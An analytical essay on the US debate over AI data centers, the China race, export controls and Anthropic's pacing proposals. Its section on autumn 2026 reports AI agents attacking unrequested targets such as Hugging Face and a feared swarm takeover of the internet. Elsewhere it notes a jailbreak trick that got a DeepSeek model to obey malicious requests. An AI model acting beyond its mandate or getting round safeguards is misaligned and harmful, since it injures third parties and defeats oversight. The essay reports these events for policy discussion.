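Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on all large AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, worker protection and the environment. The United States could lose much of its lead in computing power during a long pause, and Leamer is right that the pause would not bind China. Local opposition is also growing. Leamer cited an estimate by the research group Data Center Watch that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects over two years. PBS's *Janesville, once a symbol of the Great Recession* reported the group's later estimate of $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Both totals include delayed projects, which companies may still build.

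On economic dependence, Leamer's main figure is that data center investment accounted for 92 percent of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. This suggests that growth relied heavily on one kind of spending, which is a risk as well as a strength, but it doesn't show that building less would make the country depend on China. Building faster could increase dependence on Chinese batteries. Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* reports that China supplies 59 percent of American imports of lithium-ion batteries and makes 99 percent of the cathodes for the type that data centers prefer. The coalition has a reason to stress this because it favors tariffs, but faster permits would not produce American batteries or transformers.

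Leamer offers the least evidence for his claim about global rules. He wrote that if America pauses, "Beijing will set the global rules that follow", but he named no rule, country or standards body. He could have argued that countries using American AI services are more likely to accept American standards. Their acceptance would depend on exports, diplomacy and, as Mehta argued, a federal AI law to offer other countries, at least as much as on the number of data centers in Ohio.

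### Whether the jobs depend on beating China

Most of the jobs Leamer describes would come from building data centers, no matter which country leads the AI race. The electricians in Abilene earn $35 an hour because OpenAI and its partners want the site finished, and they would earn the same if China's best model were a year behind or a month ahead. The permanent jobs in Mount Pleasant depend on Microsoft's customers, and the property taxes depend on the buildings.

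Competition with China could affect American jobs indirectly. If Chinese companies took a large share of the world market for AI services, American companies would have less revenue and less reason to build data centers. Fear of losing to China may also make Congress and investors more willing to pay for construction now. But these effects are uncertain and would take years, while the jobs in the campaign's ads are mostly local and immediate. A town deciding on a data center has more reason to ask about permanent staff, taxes and electricity bills than about China.

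The industry's most concrete offer concerns electricity bills. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, have signed a pledge promoted by Trump to pay for the power generation and grid upgrades their projects need, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). The complaint behind the pledge is serious, since power supply costs in PJM, a mid-Atlantic and Midwestern grid region, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a single year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

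### The theory that China funds the opposition

Some supporters of data centers believe China is paying for the campaign against them. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that some of the opposition was "foreign-sourced dark money", and Baker said on the podcast All-In that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign. The television investor Kevin O'Leary accused two Utah organizations of working for the Chinese government against his planned data center. Power the Future, an advocacy group, asked Congress to investigate what it called a "potentially foreign-backed" campaign, Fox News reported. The economist Vance Ginn wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* (2026) that there was "some evidence" of direct Chinese payments to opponents, but he did not say what the evidence was.

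Build American AI has alleged Chinese-linked support for the opposition, but not payment by the Chinese government. Its social media posts, which Ecarma quotes, said that "China-aligned networks helped fuel" campaigns that had stalled $23.6 billion of projects in 14 states. The posts drew on a report about a leftist organization in California, and Ecarma calls the report dubious. In an earlier article, published in May, Leamer said only that opponents' arguments matched those of Chinese state media and that their movement was a gift to Beijing.

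NPR looked into the theory in June and found little to support it, in a report WNYC published as *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The two Utah organizations denied O'Leary's accusation. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to its annual revenue over the previous decade, although O'Leary had spoken of millions from China. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR "we haven't found much". He could not rule out secret payments, but he thought China did not need to make them because the opponents were real people with their own opinions.

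In the one documented Chinese operation, a cluster of accounts posing as Americans used ChatGPT to write posts against data centers. A private Chinese firm probably ran the accounts for provincial governments. OpenAI banned them and said that the posts got little attention and that the debate over data centers had begun earlier. That assessment is more credible because OpenAI wants to build data centers and would benefit if voters blamed China for the opposition.

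The opposition in Wisconsin came from local people. In Caledonia, a few miles from Mount Pleasant, a retired bank executive named Prescott Balch helped organize residents against another Microsoft data center, and the company dropped the plan.

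## Leamer against Anthropic: what winning means and where safety fits

Nathan Leamer and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, both want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they mean different things by it. Anthropic cares most about who builds the most capable AI, while Leamer cares most about whose AI the world ends up using.

Washington has been divided for years on what winning means. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials feared that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain lasting dominance. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. Under Trump, the White House AI adviser David Sacks took a view close to Leamer's, saying that winning means "the world runs on the American technology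 stack, rather than China's".

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on May 14, the company divides the competition with China into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips, data centers and models the world economy runs on.
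- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies.

Anthropic ranks intelligence highest because it expects better models to change the military balance and attract customers. But it says intelligence alone is not enough, because China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

In the better of its two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028 and the lead is growing. In the worse one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, Beijing has quickly adopted them in its economy and army, and Huawei and Alibaba data centers sell cheap AI across the developing world.

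Anthropic thinks the outcome depends mainly on computing power. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centers (which US export law does not prevent), and distilling American models. It therefore wants tighter export controls with more money for enforcement, a law making clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and government help in selling American AI abroad.

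A lead of 12 to 24 months is an ambitious goal. If the present lead is about six months, that lead would have to at least double. If talent and efficient design explain much of China's progress, as Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested, closing the loopholes would extend the lead by less than Anthropic hopes.

Anthropic also argues that a large lead would be safer. If Chinese developers were close, it says, American companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Its evidence is mostly about Chinese safeguards. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government center found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American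 models. These figures are good reason to worry about powerful Chinese models, but they don't show that American companies test less when the race is close.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions this part of the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding competing teams increases the danger at low capability levels but can reduce it at higher ones. That result concerns the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it casts doubt on Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it.

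### Leamer's reply

Leamer replied in the Daily Wire that Anthropic was using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would protect its own market position. He argued that if intelligence matters most, the companies that build the most advanced closed models look indispensable, and Anthropic is one of them. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer.

Leamer thinks most businesses don't need the best model. He wrote that one with "80% of frontier capability at 20% of the cost" would win far more customers than a slightly better model at a premium price. He fears that China will flood world markets with "good enough" AI, much of it open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify the trained model. Leamer gave no market data, but in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official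 now at Brookings and MIT, said that American companies use Chinese open models for simpler work because they cost 5 percent as much as American ones. He said the companies privately admit to being uncomfortable with the Chinese models.

Leamer wrote that export controls may slow China in the short term but cannot make foreign companies choose American AI. In the long run, the controls could speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and push other countries toward non-American suppliers. He wants American models and computing power to become the global standard.

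Leamer accepts more of Anthropic's program than his tone suggests. He would close loopholes in the export controls, strengthen enforcement against smuggling and the use of foreign data centers to evade the controls, and defend American models from distillation. He concedes that Anthropic's worry about open-weight models has merit, because users can remove the models' safeguards.

Some of Leamer's criticisms don't fit Anthropic's paper. He says Anthropic's "core bet" is to build a strict domestic safety regime and then negotiate with China, but the paper recommends no such regime. It does recommend promoting American AI abroad, which is also Leamer's goal. He warns of cheap, "good enough" Chinese AI, and the paper's worse scenario describes the same threat in the same words. Anthropic also doesn't propose restricting open models in general, although Ding cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's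 argument that the paper's broad language about distillation could hurt American developers.

Leamer's case is stronger when he points to Anthropic's lobbying elsewhere for testing and reporting rules. He could also have said that the paper devotes one short paragraph of recommendations to exports and far more space to holding China back.

### Cheap models and the state laws

If cheap Chinese models are the main threat, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 are odd laws to fight, because most of the laws' requirements wouldn't apply to an American startup trying to undercut a Chinese open model.

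Complying with state reporting rules also costs very little compared with the price difference between American and Chinese models. At the ratio Edelman gave, a job that costs $100 on an American model costs $5 on a Chinese one. Even if the rules accounted for $1 of that $100, repealing them would only lower the American price to $99.

Leamer's best reply would be that cheap models often come from expensive ones. A developer can distill its largest model into a smaller one, so a law that delays the large model may delay the cheap one too. Large companies may also be the only American firms that can afford to give away strong open models. A company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so legal risk may discourage open releases more than closed ones. These are reasonable arguments against a law that bans or delays releases, as the early version of RAISE could have done,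 but weak ones against a duty to publish a report by the release date.

Edelman gives Leamer some support here. He told Brookings that one of America's strengths in innovation is that the government does not, for now, review models before they reach the market. But the two state laws don't introduce such a review.

Leamer's concern with adoption is a better argument against laws on businesses that use AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, than against laws on AI developers, such as RAISE. Yet Leading the Future spent $8 million against RAISE's sponsor.

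### Whether export controls backfire

Chan told Brookings that export controls limit Chinese developers' computing power and slow their progress in the near term. He thinks that over a longer period they also encourage China to reproduce almost the entire semiconductor supply chain at home, and that no country has ever done this. He doubts that Huawei's individual chips will match Nvidia's, but Chinese companies are linking more chips together, and he thinks they may make chips good enough to run models at scale. Such chips might be enough for the cheap exports Leamer fears.

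Anthropic answers that Beijing began its major chip programs years before the controls. Self-sufficiency was therefore already a goal, though the controls could still have led Beijing to pursue it with more money and urgency. Edelman wonders whether American restrictions strengthened economic nationalists in Beijing, and says "we may never know".

The case for the controls depends largely on how soon AI changes the balance of power. If that happens by 2028, as Anthropic expects, slowing China for a few years helps a great deal, and an independent Chinese chip industry in the 2030s may come too late to matter. If it takes a decade or more, the controls help less and their side effects matter more, as Ding argues in ChinAI. Leamer's objection is much stronger on the slower timetable, but he doesn't say which one he expects.

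### The interests on each side

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. It sells closed models at the top of the market, so it gains if Chinese rivals have fewer chips and can't copy its models' outputs. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion.

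But Leamer goes too far when he says that "only Anthropic" could navigate the rules it wants. OpenAI welcomed RAISE, and both OpenAI and Google have condemned distillation attacks.

The backers of Leamer's own network also have money at stake. OpenAI, whose president is one of them, competes with Anthropic for the same customers. Andreessen Horowitz's startups could gain from cheap open models as well as from lighter rules. Perplexity, another early supporter of Leading the Future, has helped to spread the kind of AI that Leamer warns about. It lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to ChinAI. Perplexity previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove its censorship.

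### Whether there is a race

Chan told Brookings that the idea of a race "flattens everything". He thinks American developers are trying to build AGI, while China's leaders want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. He expects the United States to lead in the most advanced models and software, and China to innovate faster in robots and self-driving vehicles.

Edelman thinks racing is a real political and economic motive in China, whereas in the United States it is more often a justification for policies people already wanted. He still wants the United States to stay at the frontier. But he compares cheap Chinese AI to 5G, where the United States built good networks and still ended up relying on foreign hardware. Leamer also argues from the history of telecommunications.

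Ding's main objection to Anthropic's paper is that new technologies spread slowly. Anthropic expects armies to field new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years", but Ding found that electricity took decades to transform them. He also doubts that China would make better use of equally good models, because Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. This is a problem for Anthropic's worse scenario but matters less to Leamer, who is mainly worried about China's exports.

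Ding also mocked predictions that transformative AI was two years away. That part of his criticism looks weaker now. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was reporting that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Ding's point about adoption still holds, since companies and armies have to reorganize around new tools.

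Transformer gives reasons to be suspicious of the companies that promote the race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used it to support requests such as looser copyright limits on training data. Transformer also names Amodei as a key promoter of the idea of a race, and discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic.

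The race framing can be partly true even if companies profit from it. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, defended it by comparing a Chinese AI model to the Soviet satellite, on the grounds that the model comes from an adversary that doesn't share American freedoms, laws or values. The argument is most persuasive on cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own, and even Chan said it would be bad for the United States if China had such a model first.

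### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI's growing role in building new AI could outrun people's ability to control it. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets no one had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

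He proposed that frontier companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well, and that coordination could provide that time without giving up America's lead.

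Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed publicly, but Trump did not. Asked the next day about slowing down or regulating the industry, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but named none, and suggested that winning would help address the risks. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

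On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause and wanted to keep the export controls on China. The plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

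Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a company has shaped regulation to suit itself. Leamer makes the same complaint about the May paper. The charge has some merit, because slowing everyone down could help the leading company. But the law would bind Anthropic too, and Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. One company can do little by slowing down alone, though. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

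Leamer does not appear to have responded publicly to the pacing proposals. Responding could be awkward for his network, since Altman runs OpenAI and its president is one of the network's main backers.

### Slowing alone or with China

The China argument is much stronger against Amodei's proposed waiting period than against the state laws. If the American lead is six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to half of it, assuming the wait delayed American progress by the same amount and China did not slow down. A week of state paperwork would use up about 4 percent. The actual loss from waiting would probably be smaller, because developers could continue other research and Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to copy. But further waits would add to the loss.

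Racing also adds risk, because a company that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short. If Amodei is right about what a stronger swarm of agents could do, a poorly tested American model could cause enormous damage in the United States no matter which country was ahead. A lead would reduce that risk only if developers used some of the extra time for testing.

An agreement with China could greatly reduce the disadvantage of slowing down. If both countries slowed equally, the gap between them would stay about the same and developers in both would have more time for safety work. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, told reporters he hoped for "mutual slowing".

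The main difficulty is cheating. Each government would need a way to check the other's large data centers and training runs, and chip smuggling into China shows how hard it can be to know where the hardware is. Imperfect checks could be enough if they revealed cheating before the cheater caught up. The United States might tolerate a system that took two months to detect a violation if it had a six-month lead, but it could not if its lead were only one month.

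This gives Anthropic another argument for a large lead, which it says would also improve Washington's bargaining position. But Ding argues in ChinAI that tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation, especially if verification depended on features built into the chips. China would have less reason to accept such chips if it could make its own.

The two governments have so far agreed on much less. When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not limit training or let either side inspect the other's data centers. Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.
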